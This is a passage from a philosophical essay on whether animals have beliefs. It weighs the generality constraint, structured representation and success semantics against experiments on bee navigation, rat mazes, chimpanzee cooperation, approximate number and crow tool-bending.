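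Bees are hard to place on this scale. A bee that follows another bee's dance comes to represent nectar it can't see or smell, but the dance has just prompted it to do so. Carruthers would count this as belief, while Camp's account would probably put it at or near the lowest grade. Carruthers also thinks that an animal can plan before it can suppose anything, whereas for Camp an animal that works out a plan already has some of the freedom that Camp attributes to supposition.

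Her conclusion extends to belief only if beliefs consist of concepts.

### Starzak and Newen's criteria for animal belief

Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, apply the idea of degrees to belief itself and leave open whether the simplest beliefs are conceptual. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), a summary from the university where both philosophers worked, lists four criteria:

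1. The animal has information about the world.
2. It can use this information flexibly, by combining it with different motivations to produce different behaviour.
3. The information has internal structure, so the animal can process aspects of it separately.
4. The animal can recombine these components in new ways, and the result can guide flexible behaviour.

The third and fourth criteria require internal structure. A lookup-table mind with several desires could meet the first two, and so could many of the states that success semantics counts as beliefs. Evans's rat fails the second if Evans was right that its state serves only one project. The paper groups the conditions differently and also requires that a believer be able to sort new information and adjust its states in response to new evidence, a condition the summary leaves out.

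Rats in a maze with eight arms illustrate the criteria. They can learn that if they find ordinary food in the second arm in the morning, they will find chocolate in the seventh arm at midday. Starzak and Newen take the rats' information to have separate components for the type of food, the place and the time. Success in the maze doesn't show this by itself, since a rat could store the whole rule as one entry. Better evidence is that the rats can quickly learn new rules of the same kind when the experimenters change the task, and that they can treat one maze as two independent sets of three arms, ignoring the remaining two. A creature that stored every rule whole could perhaps learn these things too, but it would have to start from scratch each time.

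Carruthers thinks that a belief must be fully separate from motivation. Starzak and Newen think that states can be more or less "belief-like", depending on how loosely they are tied to particular actions and how freely the animal can combine them. They find this more plausible in evolutionary terms, since the separation could have developed gradually. Some of an animal's states can also be more belief-like than others. For example, vervet monkeys represent eagles, snakes and leopards in ways that lead almost directly to a particular kind of escape, but they use what they know about social relations for many different purposes.

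This requirement seems too easy to meet, because even very simple animals show some flexibility. Starzak and Newen concede that it would be big news if frogs turned out to have beliefs, and that we shouldn't reach that conclusion just by redefining belief. They respond by treating flexibility as a measure of how belief-like an animal's states are, with no sharp line between belief and its absence.

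But a single scale may be too simple. The lookup-table mind with many desires has states that aren't tied to any particular action, but those states have no parts. The agent that only wants to keep an accurate log can recombine its thoughts freely but uses them for one purpose. It isn't obvious which agent's states are more like beliefs. Starzak and Newen say that their criteria are not independent, and the two kinds of flexibility may well have developed together in animals, but a machine's designer could provide one without the other.

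Fodor and others who think that beliefs must have a language-like format will object that flexible behaviour can't show that an animal's states have this format. Starzak and Newen answer that much human action depends on implicit beliefs with rather vague contents, which people distort when they put them into words. If those count as beliefs, we can't require rats' beliefs to be as precise as sentences. This answers the demand for precise content well, but states with vague contents might still have a strict structure, so it doesn't settle whether beliefs need a language-like format.

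### Does a bee have one concept of the hive?

Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, accepts that bees compute with structured representations but denies that these are concepts. He imagines a bee whose outdoor navigation system can represent blue and whose indoor system can represent the smell of wax. The bee would have to be outside to think that the hive is blue, and inside to think that it smells of wax. Both thoughts are about hives, but the bee represents the hive differently and draws different inferences in each case, and nothing connects the two representations. In people, language may make this connection, allowing them to combine what they know about a thing under different descriptions.

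He makes a similar point about colour. If one system recognises flowers and another navigates, the thoughts that the flower is yellow and that the hive is yellow draw on separate capacities. Evans held that a thinker uses the same ability each time. On this argument, a bee might appear to recombine a single idea of yellow when it has two unconnected ones.

This is a problem for Clapp and Duhau's defence of the strong constraint. The more sharply we separate the bee's two systems to explain why it need not form mixed thoughts, the less reason we have to say that it has a single concept of the hive. But if we connect the systems to give it one concept, the missing combinations become real gaps again.

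Carruthers's argument probably still works if bees have separate concepts of the hive for use indoors and outdoors, because both flights in his example take place outdoors and the outdoor concept recurs in beliefs about different directions, distances and kinds of food. Aguilera Dreyse acknowledges that his colour example is fictional, so it shows what could happen in a mind made of separate systems and not what happens in bees.

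Aguilera Dreyse also objects that the weak constraint requires too little. A system with a few concepts and permanently fixed rules for combining them would satisfy it, even though the system could never use those concepts outside their evolved roles. In his view, a thinker must be able to detach a concept from its present role and use it in new thoughts.

But a state can have parts even if the rules that operate on it are fixed. A pocket calculator's circuits never change, yet the digit 7 makes a systematic contribution to every sum it occurs in. A calculator has no beliefs, which supports Aguilera Dreyse's view that compositional structure alone is not enough for thought. Carruthers agrees, since he also requires desires that combine with beliefs to produce action. They disagree about whether a believer must also be able to use its concepts in ways that its inherited machinery doesn't provide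 for. Aguilera Dreyse allows that a more sophisticated modular mind, with some way to integrate its systems, might escape his objections.

### If bees, why not plants?

Calvo Garzón (2008), in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems*, argues that if bees have minds by Carruthers's reasoning, plants do too:

1. Carruthers requires states with parts that keep the same form and content from one thought to another, as written symbols do.
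2. Neural networks can behave systematically without such parts, because they store everything in overlapping patterns across the same connections. It would be just as reasonable to require belief and desire states of that kind.
3. A plant processes information through many cells working in parallel without a central processor, so it can meet the revised requirement.
4. Some plants use stored information. Their leaves turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and can go on doing so for up to four days without tracking the sun by day.
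5. Bees also estimate the position of the sun when they can't see it. So if this shows that bees have minds, it shows that plants have them too.

Most people would reject the conclusion, and Calvo Garzón offers it as a step towards a reductio. He admits that the argument has no force against anyone who is willing to say that plants have minds.

Carruthers can object to the second step. He required parts because the bee uses the same information with different desires and in different combinations. Even if overlapping patterns could support this flexible use as well as symbols can, one would still need to show that the plant does something similar. The plant in the example uses its information only to turn its leaves. As with Evans's rat, the weak constraint gives no reason to think that the plant's state has parts.

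The plant argument is more troublesome for anyone who thinks that being able to represent absent things is enough for belief, since the leaves respond to a sunrise that hasn't happened yet. Calvo Garzón also asks what justifies attributing content to the states of insects but not to those of plants. A supporter of success semantics could answer that the bee's state has a definite content because several different actions succeed under the same condition. The leaf movement is only one action, and the condition for its success could be described in many ways.

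### Weiskopf's argument about modular minds

In *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought*, Daniel Weiskopf objects that modular minds can't satisfy the generality constraint. A module handles a restricted range of information and works largely in isolation. Two concepts can combine only if some system accepts both, so if a mind consists of modules, many pairs of concepts can never combine.

A modular theory could fix this by adding a module for each missing combination, but even 50 concepts make 1,225 pairs. It could instead add a system that accepts every concept, but such a system would hardly be a module.

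Aguilera Dreyse reports that Carruthers holds that only creatures with language can integrate thoughts from different modules. That might explain why people are more flexible than bees. But if the language system can take in content from every module, it looks much like the general system his theory was meant to avoid.

This is a serious problem for a modular theory of the human mind, because people seem to combine concepts from very different areas. It counts against bees having beliefs only if conceptual thought requires free recombination, which Carruthers denies. The bee only needs to combine its concepts of nectar, direction and hive within one system to fly to the food and back.

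## The case that belief needs no recombinable parts

A success semanticist can accept Carruthers's whole account of how bees navigate and still deny that having parts is what makes a bee's states beliefs. Whyte's formula concerns what a state does in combination with desires and leaves open what the state is made of. On this view, whether a believer's states have parts is an empirical question, like whether it has a cortex.

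Even people who think that thought has a language-like structure may treat this as a discovery. In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum survey evidence from five branches of psychology and conclude that minds regularly use a language-like format, with separate constituents and a predicate-argument structure. If research was needed to establish this, the evidence could have shown otherwise, and few people would then have concluded that nobody believes anything.

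This doesn't settle the matter, because discoveries sometimes reveal what a thing is. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, and we now deny that anything else is water. The success semanticist therefore needs to explain why structure would be common among believers if belief doesn't require it.

### The argument from efficiency

Suppose an agent tracks 20 individuals and can register 15 properties of each. That allows 300 thoughts of the form "a is F". A lookup-table mind needs a separate state for each, while an agent whose thoughts share parts needs 35 abilities and a way to combine them.

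The difference grows as the agents have more to think about. If both also start to think about who fears whom, there are 380 more possible thoughts about the 20 villagers, not counting fear of oneself. The lookup-table mind then needs 680 states, and the other agent needs 36 abilities.

Shared parts also make learning faster. Suppose each agent has encountered every villager in only three of the 15 conditions, or 60 combinations. The lookup-table mind has nothing to guide it in the other 240. If an agent with the same experience succeeds in most of them, it is probably reusing what it learned, and shared parts are the obvious way to do that. A theorem about artificial agents supports a similar inference, that an agent competent at a wide range of goals has learned a model of the world.

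The argument is weaker for minds that can have only a few thoughts. With two individuals and two properties, there are four thoughts and four parts, so sharing parts saves nothing. With three individuals and two properties, there are six thoughts and five parts, so sharing saves one state, and the machinery for combining the parts could easily use that up. So we have little reason to expect shared parts in an agent as simple as Ramsey's chicken.

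Larger minds that succeed widely are likely to have shared parts, but that doesn't make shared parts essential to belief. Birds that fly long distances tend to be light because a heavy bird would need too much energy, but a heavy bird that somehow managed the journey would still have flown. Similarly, according to the success semanticist, a mind that stored all 300 states and acted well on them would still have 300 beliefs. It would be slower to form beliefs about a new villager, but that is a limit on its learning, not a reason to doubt the beliefs it already has.

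Efficiency explains why structure would be common among believers even if belief doesn't require it. A critic can still insist that the mind with 300 separate states never understood hunger, but efficiency doesn't support that claim, so the critic needs an argument like Evans's.

### Hurley on reasons bound to a context

In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley defends the related view that an animal can act for reasons of its own without full conceptual abilities. Those abilities let someone take information apart, recombine the elements and use them in inferences on any subject. The animal does need to combine its ends flexibly with what it perceives about the means to them, and it must be capable of making a mistake.

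Experiments on rats illustrate the flexibility she has in mind. A rat will keep approaching the place where food normally arrives even if doing so prevents the food from coming. But if pressing a lever stops producing food, the rat presses it less. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that only the lever pressing is an intentional action, because only it responds to information about the action's effects. Yet behavior that is more flexible in one respect may be less flexible in another, since lever pressing is slower than approaching to respond to a change in what the rat wants. When experimenters make sugar unattractive by pairing it with nausea, the rats immediately approach it less, but they keep pressing the lever until they have encountered the sugar again.

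Hurley thinks an animal's flexibility can also be limited to a particular context. She imagines a monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C, infers that A is dominant over C, and uses this conclusion for various purposes. The same monkey might know that one tree has more fruit than a second, and the second more than a third, but be unable to infer that the first has more than the third. It would have reasons of its own in social life that did not carry over to foraging. Hurley claims only that this is possible, but if it is, reasons for action don't require full conceptual abilities.

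However, Hurley's monkey doesn't clearly violate the generality constraint. It might be able to think that the first tree has more fruit than the third but unable to infer this from the other two comparisons. Evans requires only that the monkey can entertain the thought, not that it can reach it by reasoning.

Her example of a real animal is a chimpanzee called Sheba, whom Sarah Boysen and colleagues tested with two dishes of sweets. Whichever dish Sheba pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and Sheba got the other one. She kept pointing to the larger amount and so kept getting the smaller. Sheba already knew the numerals 1 to 4, and when Boysen put numerals in the dishes instead of sweets, she immediately began to choose the smaller number more often than chance. When the sweets came back, she went back to pointing to the larger amount.

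Another possible explanation is that Sheba understood the rule all along but couldn't stop herself from pointing at the bigger pile. Boysen's group later gave five chimpanzees a choice between sweets and a numeral. If the pull of the sweets were the problem, this should have been especially hard, since a numeral is much less tempting. Three did as well as they had with two numerals, and the other two performed at chance. Hurley takes this to favour her interpretation, that the symbols made a reason available to the animal, but she grants that neither explanation may fit every chimpanzee.

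She separates practical from theoretical reason because people who think that reasons require concepts usually have reasons for belief in mind. If reasons for action were just reasons to believe something about what one should do, she argues, it would be hard to see how someone could truly have conflicting reasons for action. A parent may have a good reason to stay with a sick child and a good reason to go to work, and both reasons are real even though the parent cannot do both. Having a practical reason is therefore different from accepting a conclusion about what to do, and it need not involve the general concepts that such a conclusion would contain. Practical knowledge is often knowledge of how to do something in a particular setting, so we should expect it to be harder to transfer to other settings.

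This is a strong case that animals act for reasons, but a critic can accept it and still say that animals lack beliefs. Hurley applies her requirements mainly to perceptions and intentions to move, not to beliefs and desires. She also thinks it implausible that a creature could act for a reason without being able to generalise it at all. She allows that one could describe this limited ability as having rudimentary concepts, which would make her view close to Camp's.

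She gives the success semanticist more help on the question of what is inside the agent. She thinks the structure of a thought need not reappear in the brain processes behind it. Even if our neural networks were a reliable but unreadable "bowl of spaghetti", she says, our rationality would not be threatened, and she dismisses worries about lookup tables as overwrought and biologically irrelevant. If she is right, finding no recombinable parts inside an agent would not show that it had no thoughts, though it might still fail Evans's test because of what it could not do.

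### Beck's argument from approximate number

Jacob Beck argues that some thoughts recombine only up to a point. His examples are analogue magnitude states, which represent a quantity through something in them that varies with it, roughly as a mercury thermometer represents temperature. People, including newborn babies, and many animals use such states to estimate how many things there are without counting. The states guide action as well as perception. *Numerical Representation for Action in Crows Obeys the Weber-Fechner Law* reports that two carrion crows learned to peck between one and five times to match a signal, and that their performance showed the same regularities as judgements of perceived number.

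A creature's ability to tell two quantities apart in this way depends on their ratio. This is known as Weber's law. It is easier to tell 8 dots from 10 than 10 from 12, although the difference is two in both cases. Clarke (2023), in *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind*, illustrates Beck's argument with an experiment on six-month-old infants by Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke. Infants who had grown bored with pictures of 8 dots looked longer at 16 dots, but not at 12. Those who had grown bored with 16 dots looked longer at 8 or 32, but not at 12 or 24. The infants seemed to need a ratio of at least 1 to 2 to tell the quantities apart.

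If they do need that ratio, some comparisons are available to them and others are not:

| Thought | Ratio | Available to the infant? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 is less than 16 | 1:2 | yes |
| 12 is less than 24 | 1:2 | yes |
| 8 is less than 12 | 2:3 | no |
| 12 is less than 16 | 3:4 | no |

An infant that can think the first two thoughts can represent 12 and 16, and can represent one quantity as less than another. The generality constraint then requires that it can also think that 12 is less than 16. Beck argues that it can't, because the ratio is too close to 1:1. He makes the argument about pigeons, but it would apply to any creature with such a limit, even a much finer one.

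The infant's missing thoughts are harder to explain away than the bee's. Clapp and Duhau could say that the bee's missing thoughts would mix two separate systems, but the infant's two quantities and the comparison between them all belong to one system.

In *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, Beck (2011) concludes that nonconceptual content occurs in some states used in thinking, not only in perception. Some thought therefore lacks full generality. He adds that whether a mental state has such content is largely an empirical question about the structure of the underlying neural representations, which fits the success semanticist's view that we have to discover structure.

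But the argument doesn't show that a belief could have no parts. The infant appears to use its representation of 12 in one comparison and could use it in others, such as representing 12 as less than 30, so it may well satisfy Carruthers's weak constraint. Beck's case counts against the strict position if these states are beliefs, but a strict critic who follows Evans will deny that they are.

In *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content* (2014), a reply to Beck in *Mind*, Gray objects that Beck considers the wrong concepts. Pigeons probably have no concept of exactly 38, but they may have a "numerical-ish" concept, 38ish. Gray distinguishes two accounts of such concepts. On a centred account, 37ish is less than 38ish, so a pigeon that can't tell them apart still has a gap in what it can think. On a diffuse account, which Gray prefers, 38ish is less than 50ish but not less than 40ish.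 A pigeon that treats 38 and 40 pecks alike would then be comparing them correctly.

Beck published an answer in *Mind* the same year. As Clarke explains, Beck's argument does not depend on exact numbers. If an infant's 8ish covers 7 to 9 and its 11ish covers 10 to 12, everything in the first range is less than everything in the second, yet an infant with a 1:2 limit couldn't think that 8ish is less than 11ish. To avoid this gap, Gray's concepts must be at least as imprecise as the animal's discrimination. The infant's 8ish could then not be less than its 12ish or even its 15ish, but it would have to be less than its 16ish.

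Concepts this vague also have odd consequences. By the same reasoning, 38ish is not less than 40ish, 40ish is not less than 42ish, and so on up to 50ish, although 38ish is less than 50ish. This makes it harder to say what amount the pigeon is thinking of, but the objection isn't decisive, because many everyday concepts have similar problems.

Clarke's objection is different and seems to me more damaging to Beck. He argues that the limit Beck's argument depends on does not exist. Discrimination gets gradually less reliable as the ratio approaches 1:1, but it doesn't suddenly stop. Xu and Spelke did not run enough trials to detect a slight ability to tell harder ratios apart. Someone who gets 53 answers right out of 100 could easily be guessing, but a guesser would be unlikely to get 1,060 right out of 2,000. When Sanford and Halberda gave adults enough trials, they could distinguish quantities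 in a ratio of 50 to 51. A model with no cut-off predicted the responses of 398 of the 410 participants significantly better than one in which people guess when the comparison gets too hard.

According to Clarke, an infant that fails to tell 12 dots from 16 still has everything it needs to think that 12 is less than 16. It often makes mistakes because it registers the quantities inaccurately. If it took the 12 dots for 14 and the 16 for 13, for example, it would think that the first collection is larger. That thought is false but uses the same parts. Clarke reports that Beck has acknowledged this problem with the supposed limit.

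The evidence from 50 to 51 concerns human adults, and someone could still find a cut-off in pigeons. But Beck's argument needs such a cut-off, and a short series of failures doesn't establish one. Approximate number may even support recombination. Clarke cites experiments in which five-year-olds who couldn't count properly saw two groups of blue dots disappear behind a block. The children could say whether there were more blue dots in total than red dots on the screen. They seem to have represented each amount separately and added the two, which they couldn't have done with only a sense of "more" or "less".

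### Nanay's restricted theory

Nanay keeps success semantics free of the demand for recombination in a different way, by applying it only to what he calls pragmatic representations, the states that immediately guide an action. To pick up an apple, an agent must represent where it is, how big it is and roughly how much it weighs. If the agent gets these right, it is more likely to succeed, even though the apple might still explode. He defines the content of such states roughly as follows:

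> A pragmatic representation is correct under condition C if and only if two conditions hold. First, C makes the action that the representation immediately guides more likely to succeed, whatever else is in the agent's mind. Second, that action is not part of a larger action that the representation also makes more likely to succeed.

The last clause is needed because a representation that guides grasping also makes reaching, which is part of grasping, more likely to succeed. The rest of the definition avoids the objections about other beliefs and locked cupboards because the representation only has to improve the agent's chances, but must do so whatever the agent believes.

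To show that these states are not beliefs, Nanay describes people throwing a basketball while wearing goggles that shift everything they see to the left. They miss at first, then learn to hit the basket. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn the throw. He argues that throughout this relearning, they see the basket in front of them and their beliefs about where it is don't change. The state that guides their throws does change, so it can't be a belief.

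A pragmatic representation also leaves out who or what the action is aimed at. Nanay considers someone who wants to slap Archibald Leach (the original name of the actor Cary Grant), and says that the same state would guide her hand in slapping Grant. That state represents the position and orientation of a face but not the man's identity, which her beliefs and earlier intentions represent.

This concedes a good deal to the critics. Success now fixes content only for states that no follower of Evans would have called thoughts. The theory doesn't explain the states that involve thinking of a particular individual, an ability Evans requires. Nanay says that the content of all other mental states is a separate question. Ramsey's chicken may still have a representation that guides it away from the caterpillar, but it would need something more to have a belief.

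He doesn't concede, however, that this something more is recombination. His objections to the original theory would apply equally to an agent that could recombine all its thoughts, because that agent might also not know that the cupboard was locked. A defender of the original theory could also borrow his appeal to probability and say that a true belief makes success more likely when the agent's other beliefs are true. Nanay accepts that beliefs raise the chance of success in this sense, but thinks the sense is too weak for his purposes. It might still be enough to identify a belief's content when combined with the many actions that the belief contributes to.

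### Believing and being in a state that works

If belief doesn't require parts, a success semanticist has to say how believing that a is F differs from merely being in a state that works when a is F. A thermostat has a state that works when the room is cold, and few people think it believes anything.

Requiring the state to serve several goals isn't enough. Hurley points out that a thermostat can use different outputs to reach the same temperature, and the same output to reach different temperatures. She thinks it falls short because it can't make mistakes, since nothing makes it true that it pursued one target badly rather than another target well. She suggests that an agent can make mistakes if it has more complex control, such as the ability to simulate the results of acting differently, and if evolution has given its states a function that they can fail to perform. She is inclined to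 think this is enough but admits that she has no conclusive argument.

Adding concepts wouldn't obviously settle which rule a reasoner is following. Suppose someone reasons correctly about who dominates whom but fails to draw the same kind of inference about trees. They may be making a mistake in following a general rule, or they may be following a rule that applies only to social life. Hurley observes that this puzzle, which comes from Saul Kripke, also arises for people with full conceptual abilities.

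Nanay's goggles example suggests that beliefs also differ from merely useful states by responding to other beliefs. Someone who learns that the dog has just eaten should stop believing that it is hungry, while a thrower's aim can stay wrong even though they know where the basket is. A lookup-table mind could meet both this requirement and Hurley's, since it could revise each of its 300 states in light of the others and sometimes get things wrong. So the difference between a belief and a merely useful state doesn't depend on recombinable parts.

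Parts matter more to the question of which belief the agent has. Success conditions can distinguish the thought that the dog is hungry from the thought that whatever lives in the kennel is hungry, because the dog might move out and another animal move in. But any action that would succeed if Cary Grant were in the room would also succeed if Archibald Leach were, since they are the same man. A person who doesn't know this can believe that Grant is in the room without believing that Leach is. If their thoughts have parts, we can say that they have two ways of thinking about him, each of which recurs in many other thoughts. The success semanticist must either count these as one belief or explain the difference by something other than success conditions.

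This problem doesn't arise for most of the 300 thoughts about the village, so the success semanticist can say that "the dog" and "hungry" are our way of describing a condition that the agent handles as a whole. The agent would still differ from us in being unable to apply what it knows about hunger to a new villager. Experimenters can test whether animals have the same limitation by giving them familiar elements in new combinations.

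## What animals can recombine

A test of recombination must use combinations the animal has not been trained on. Suppose an animal has learned to respond correctly to 15 of the 20 cells in the household table, and every individual and every property occurs somewhere among the 15. It passes if it gets the other five right on the first attempt. If it needs training on those five as well, it may only have added five entries to a lookup table.

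Almost no animal studies follow this plan exactly. Most of the relevant experiments had another purpose, such as finding out how bees measure distance, and experimenters seldom know everything a wild-caught animal has already seen or done. So for each experiment we have to ask which combination was new to the animal, and whether the animal could have succeeded without combining anything.

### The feeder on the lake

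In the best-known bee experiment, described by James and Carol Gould in *The Honey Bee* (1988), bees supposedly formed a thought and then dismissed it. Foragers learned to collect sugar water from a boat in the middle of a lake, then went home and danced, but hardly any of the bees that followed their dances came to the boat. More came as the boat approached the far shore, so the bees were apparently willing to cross water. The Goulds proposed that a follower works out where the food is supposed to be, finds on something like a map that this place is in the lake, and ignores the dance because food doesn't occur there.

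If they were right, the bee combined a direction and distance from the dance with its own memory of the lake. The combination was probably new, since few bees would ever have found nectar on open water. The bee would also have grasped a thought without accepting it. Evidence of this is valuable because an animal's behaviour usually reveals only the thoughts it accepts.

Tautz, Zhang and colleagues (2004) obtained a similar result in *Honeybee Odometry*, a study of how bees measure distance. They put a hive 190 metres from a lake in Canberra and trained about 20 marked bees to visit a feeder in a bright yellow dinghy. They then moved the dinghy in stages across the land, over 240 metres of water and across an island. The marked bees followed it all the way and danced vigorously throughout. A few newly recruited bees came while the feeder was on land and very few while it was on the water,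 but recruits reappeared at the island. Some were already searching the island's shore before the dinghy arrived.

The Goulds' map is one of four explanations that Tautz and colleagues consider, and they call it controversial. The dances might have indicated distance less precisely over water, though the researchers doubt this matters much when the only object on the lake is a yellow boat. Experienced foragers sometimes help recruits by buzzing around a feeder, but didn't do so over the water. Recruits might also have flown higher or lower than the trained bees and so misjudged how far they had gone.

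The last suggestion depends on the study's main finding, that the waggle run, the part of the dance that indicates distance, lengthened three to four times as much per metre over land as over water. Bees judge distance by how much the scene moves past their eyes, and there is little to see over a smooth lake. So a waggle run of a given length doesn't stand for a fixed number of metres. If a constituent must make the same contribution wherever it occurs, the waggle run qualifies only if it stands for an amount of passing scenery. The signal usually works well enough, because a recruit that flies the same route sees the same things.

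Camp raises a different problem for the Goulds' argument. A bee that rejects a dance's message behaves the same way as one that cannot understand it. A bee that stays at home may have considered the thought that there was food in the lake and found it implausible. But it may also have been unable to form that thought, perhaps because its memory contains no places on the water for a dance to pick out. In that case, the experiment would have revealed a gap in the bee's grid of possible thoughts.

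It now seems doubtful that bees ignore these dances. According to *Bee learning and communication*, an online encyclopedia article, nobody watched the bees inside the hive during the original experiment. When Margaret Wray and colleagues repeated it in 2008, they found no evidence that bees following the dances ignored those for implausible places. If bees do respond to these dances, the shortage of bees at the boat would have to arise after they leave the hive, for instance because they fail to find the boat.

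This removes the evidence for rejection, but it doesn't show that bees accept that there is food in the lake. Grüter, Balbuena and Farina (2008), in *Informational conflicts created by the waggle dance*, point out that a dancer also carries the scent of the food it has visited. Followers that know the scent from another place often go back there to collect food. So an observer at the hive can't tell whether a bee that sets out after following a dance is heading for the place the dance indicates.

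The lake experiment therefore no longer supports the claim that bees judge whether a message is plausible. Carruthers cited it, but his argument from the outward and homeward flights doesn't depend on it. That argument requires evidence that a bee can use information about a place in a combination it has never met before, and there are now better experiments on this.

### New routes to a place known only from a dance

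A honey bee's dance indicates how to reach food from the hive. To use this information from anywhere else, a bee has to combine it with what it knows about its own position. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, tested whether bees can do this. They trained a few bees to visit a feeder 384 metres from a hive on German farmland, then caught other bees that had followed the trained bees' dances and were about to leave the hive. None of these recruits had found food at the feeder's location before. The researchers attached a radar transponder to each recruit and released the bee at the hive or at one of five other sites, most of them hundreds of metres away.

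Most displaced bees first flew in roughly the direction indicated by the dance, as if they were still at the hive, and then began to search. Many turned towards the real location of the food. If they had learned only a flying instruction from the dance, their searches should have centred on the spot where that instruction led from the release site. In the three groups released east of the feeder, 45, 69 and 94 per cent of the bees came closer to the real location than to that spot, although their first flight had carried them away from the real location. In the two groups released to the west, 17 and 28 per cent did.

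More than half the bees in every displaced group made at least one clear run towards the food, compared with 82 per cent of the bees released at the hive. The researchers also released bees that came from a distant hive and didn't know the area. At one site none of them made such a run, but at another 38 per cent did, so some of the runs were probably accidental. None of the displaced bees landed at the feeder, which had no scent, but even among the 47 bees released at the hive, only three did.

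A bee that knows ten places could make 90 one-way trips between them. If it stored each trip separately, a dance about an eleventh place would help it get there only from the hive. If it instead stored where each place is, it could use the same dance to set a course to the new place from any of the ten. The displaced bees' searches fit stored locations better than stored trips, because the bees had never flown to the food and each began searching wherever its first flight ended.

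Not everyone accepts that bees have a map. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* acknowledges that a simpler process could explain similar earlier results, in which a bee adds a route it learned for itself to one it learned from a dance. Suppose a bee at a tree remembers that the hive is 600 metres to the west, and a dance has indicated food 300 metres east of the hive. Adding the two routes gives a course of 300 metres west, the opposite of the direction in the dance.

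Wang and colleagues argue that existing models of this sort can't explain their results, because those models rely on routes to food the bee has visited before. But for the question of recombination, it may not matter much which explanation is right. A bee that adds two routes combines something it learned from experience with something it learned from another bee to derive a course that neither contains. This seems to be the sort of thing Carruthers's weak constraint requires. The map would give the bee more combinations, but in both explanations the bee uses the same information about the food with different information about the starting point.

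A follow-up experiment suggests that bees also combine a dance with their memory of what lies along the way. Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025), in *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, trained dancers to fly north along a gravel road. They then released recruits at the hive, beside a similar road, or on open grass 185 metres from that second road. All 21 bees released at the hive initially flew straight, as did 19 of the 24 released beside the second road and 12 of the 21 released on the grass. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. But the bees released beside the second road also searched along it, and their searches were as straight as those of the bees released at the hive. The bees released on the grass mostly searched close to where they had started.

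The researchers conclude that a follower expects to see the features that the dancer saw, even though the dance indicates only a direction and a distance. Their control experiments are evidence against a general habit of following roads. The finding is still weaker evidence of recombination than the runs towards the food, because the bees may have responded partly to how much the release site looked like home. If the conclusion is right, though, the direction in the dance triggers a memory that the follower acquired separately, so a bee that knows the area gets more information from the dance.

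In Lurz (2009), a collection of essays on animal minds, Michael Tetzlaff and Georges Rey argue that bee navigation is systematic and that a language of thought best explains this. The radar experiments strengthen the first claim but give less support to the second, because a map with marked positions, or a mechanism for adding routes, would also let a bee travel between any two places it knew. In either case, everything the bee combines is spatial. These experiments provide no evidence that it could think of the hive as hungry or of a particular bee as asleep.

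### Chimpanzees that fetch a helper

Alicia Melis, Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello (2006) gave chimpanzees a task that sometimes took two of them. A tray of food lay out of reach, with a rope threaded through it, and the tray moved only if both ends of the rope were pulled together. One chimpanzee could pull both ends if they were close enough, but needed a partner if they were too far apart. A partner waited behind a door that the first chimpanzee could unlock, and the chimpanzees unlocked it more often when they needed help. In a second experiment, they could choose between two partners, one much better at pulling than the other. After working with both, they mostly chose the better one.

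The chimpanzees already knew how to pull the rope and how to open the door. They had to combine the layout of the rope with the usefulness of a partner. A chimpanzee that opened the door whenever it saw food, or whenever it saw another chimpanzee, would have done so equally often in both conditions. Opening the door also didn't by itself bring the food closer. On Camp's account this is a good sign of stimulus-independence, because the chimpanzee seems to represent a situation that doesn't exist yet, in which a partner is holding the other end of the rope.

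The experiment is less convincing, however, as a test of new combinations. The chimpanzees could see the rope, the food and the partner throughout, and over repeated trials they might have learned that opening the door leads to food when the ends are far apart. They certainly learned which partner to choose, since they showed a preference only after experience with both. A stricter test would introduce a new partner whose skill the chimpanzee had watched in some other task, and record which partner it fetched the first time. A correct choice would show that the chimpanzee could combine what it knew about the new partner with a use that had not yet brought it success.

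### The crow and the wire

In 2002, a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty seemed to pass a test of this kind. Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik put a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube and gave Betty and her mate a choice of straight and hooked wire. When her mate flew off with the hook, Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and lifted the bucket with it. Wild crows of her species make hooked tools from forked twigs, but as far as anyone knew they did so only by removing bits of wood, not by bending it. Betty seemed to have combined an idea of the tool she needed with a material she had never used in that way.

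Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016), in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, suggest that Betty, who was caught young in the wild, may already have had the habit of bending tools before she bent the wire. In their experiment, 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools from plant stems, and ten of the birds deliberately bent the shafts. Most held the stem underfoot and pulled it with the bill. One pressed the stem against a hard surface, and another wedged it upright in a hole and pulled the shaft sideways, as Betty had done with her wire. The researchers later confirmed that crows bend tools in the wild too.

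A stem springs back, so a crow has to bend it well beyond the shape it wants. Soft wire keeps its bend, so the same treatment produces a pronounced hook. A routine for adjusting wooden tools could therefore produce the hook that astonished psychologists without the crow having planned it.

Rutz and colleagues leave open the possibility that Betty understood something. She later learned to bend aluminium strips that were too straight and to straighten ones that were too curved, but she developed these techniques over many trials, so they partly reflect training. The researchers suggest giving the crow a task that straight wire would solve, a simple control that nobody carried out at the time. If she bent the wire anyway, we would have little reason to think she bent it to make a hook.

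Even on the less exciting explanation, Betty applied an old action to a new object. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* mentions the transfer of a motor pattern as one of several mechanisms that might explain a new tool. Whether such a transfer counts as recombination depends on why it happens. A crow could transfer its bending routine because it thinks of the wire as something that could be a hook, or because the wire is long and thin, like a twig, and triggers the same routine. The second would be generalisation by similarity, which a lookup-table mind can manage if its entries also match similar inputs.

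For this reason, Rutz and colleagues think rooks now provide the best evidence of spontaneous hook-making from wire. Captive rooks have done it, but nobody has seen wild rooks use tools to forage, even though rooks live around people and many researchers have studied them. So there is less reason to suspect that rooks inherited a habit of bending tools, though they might bend twigs when they build nests.

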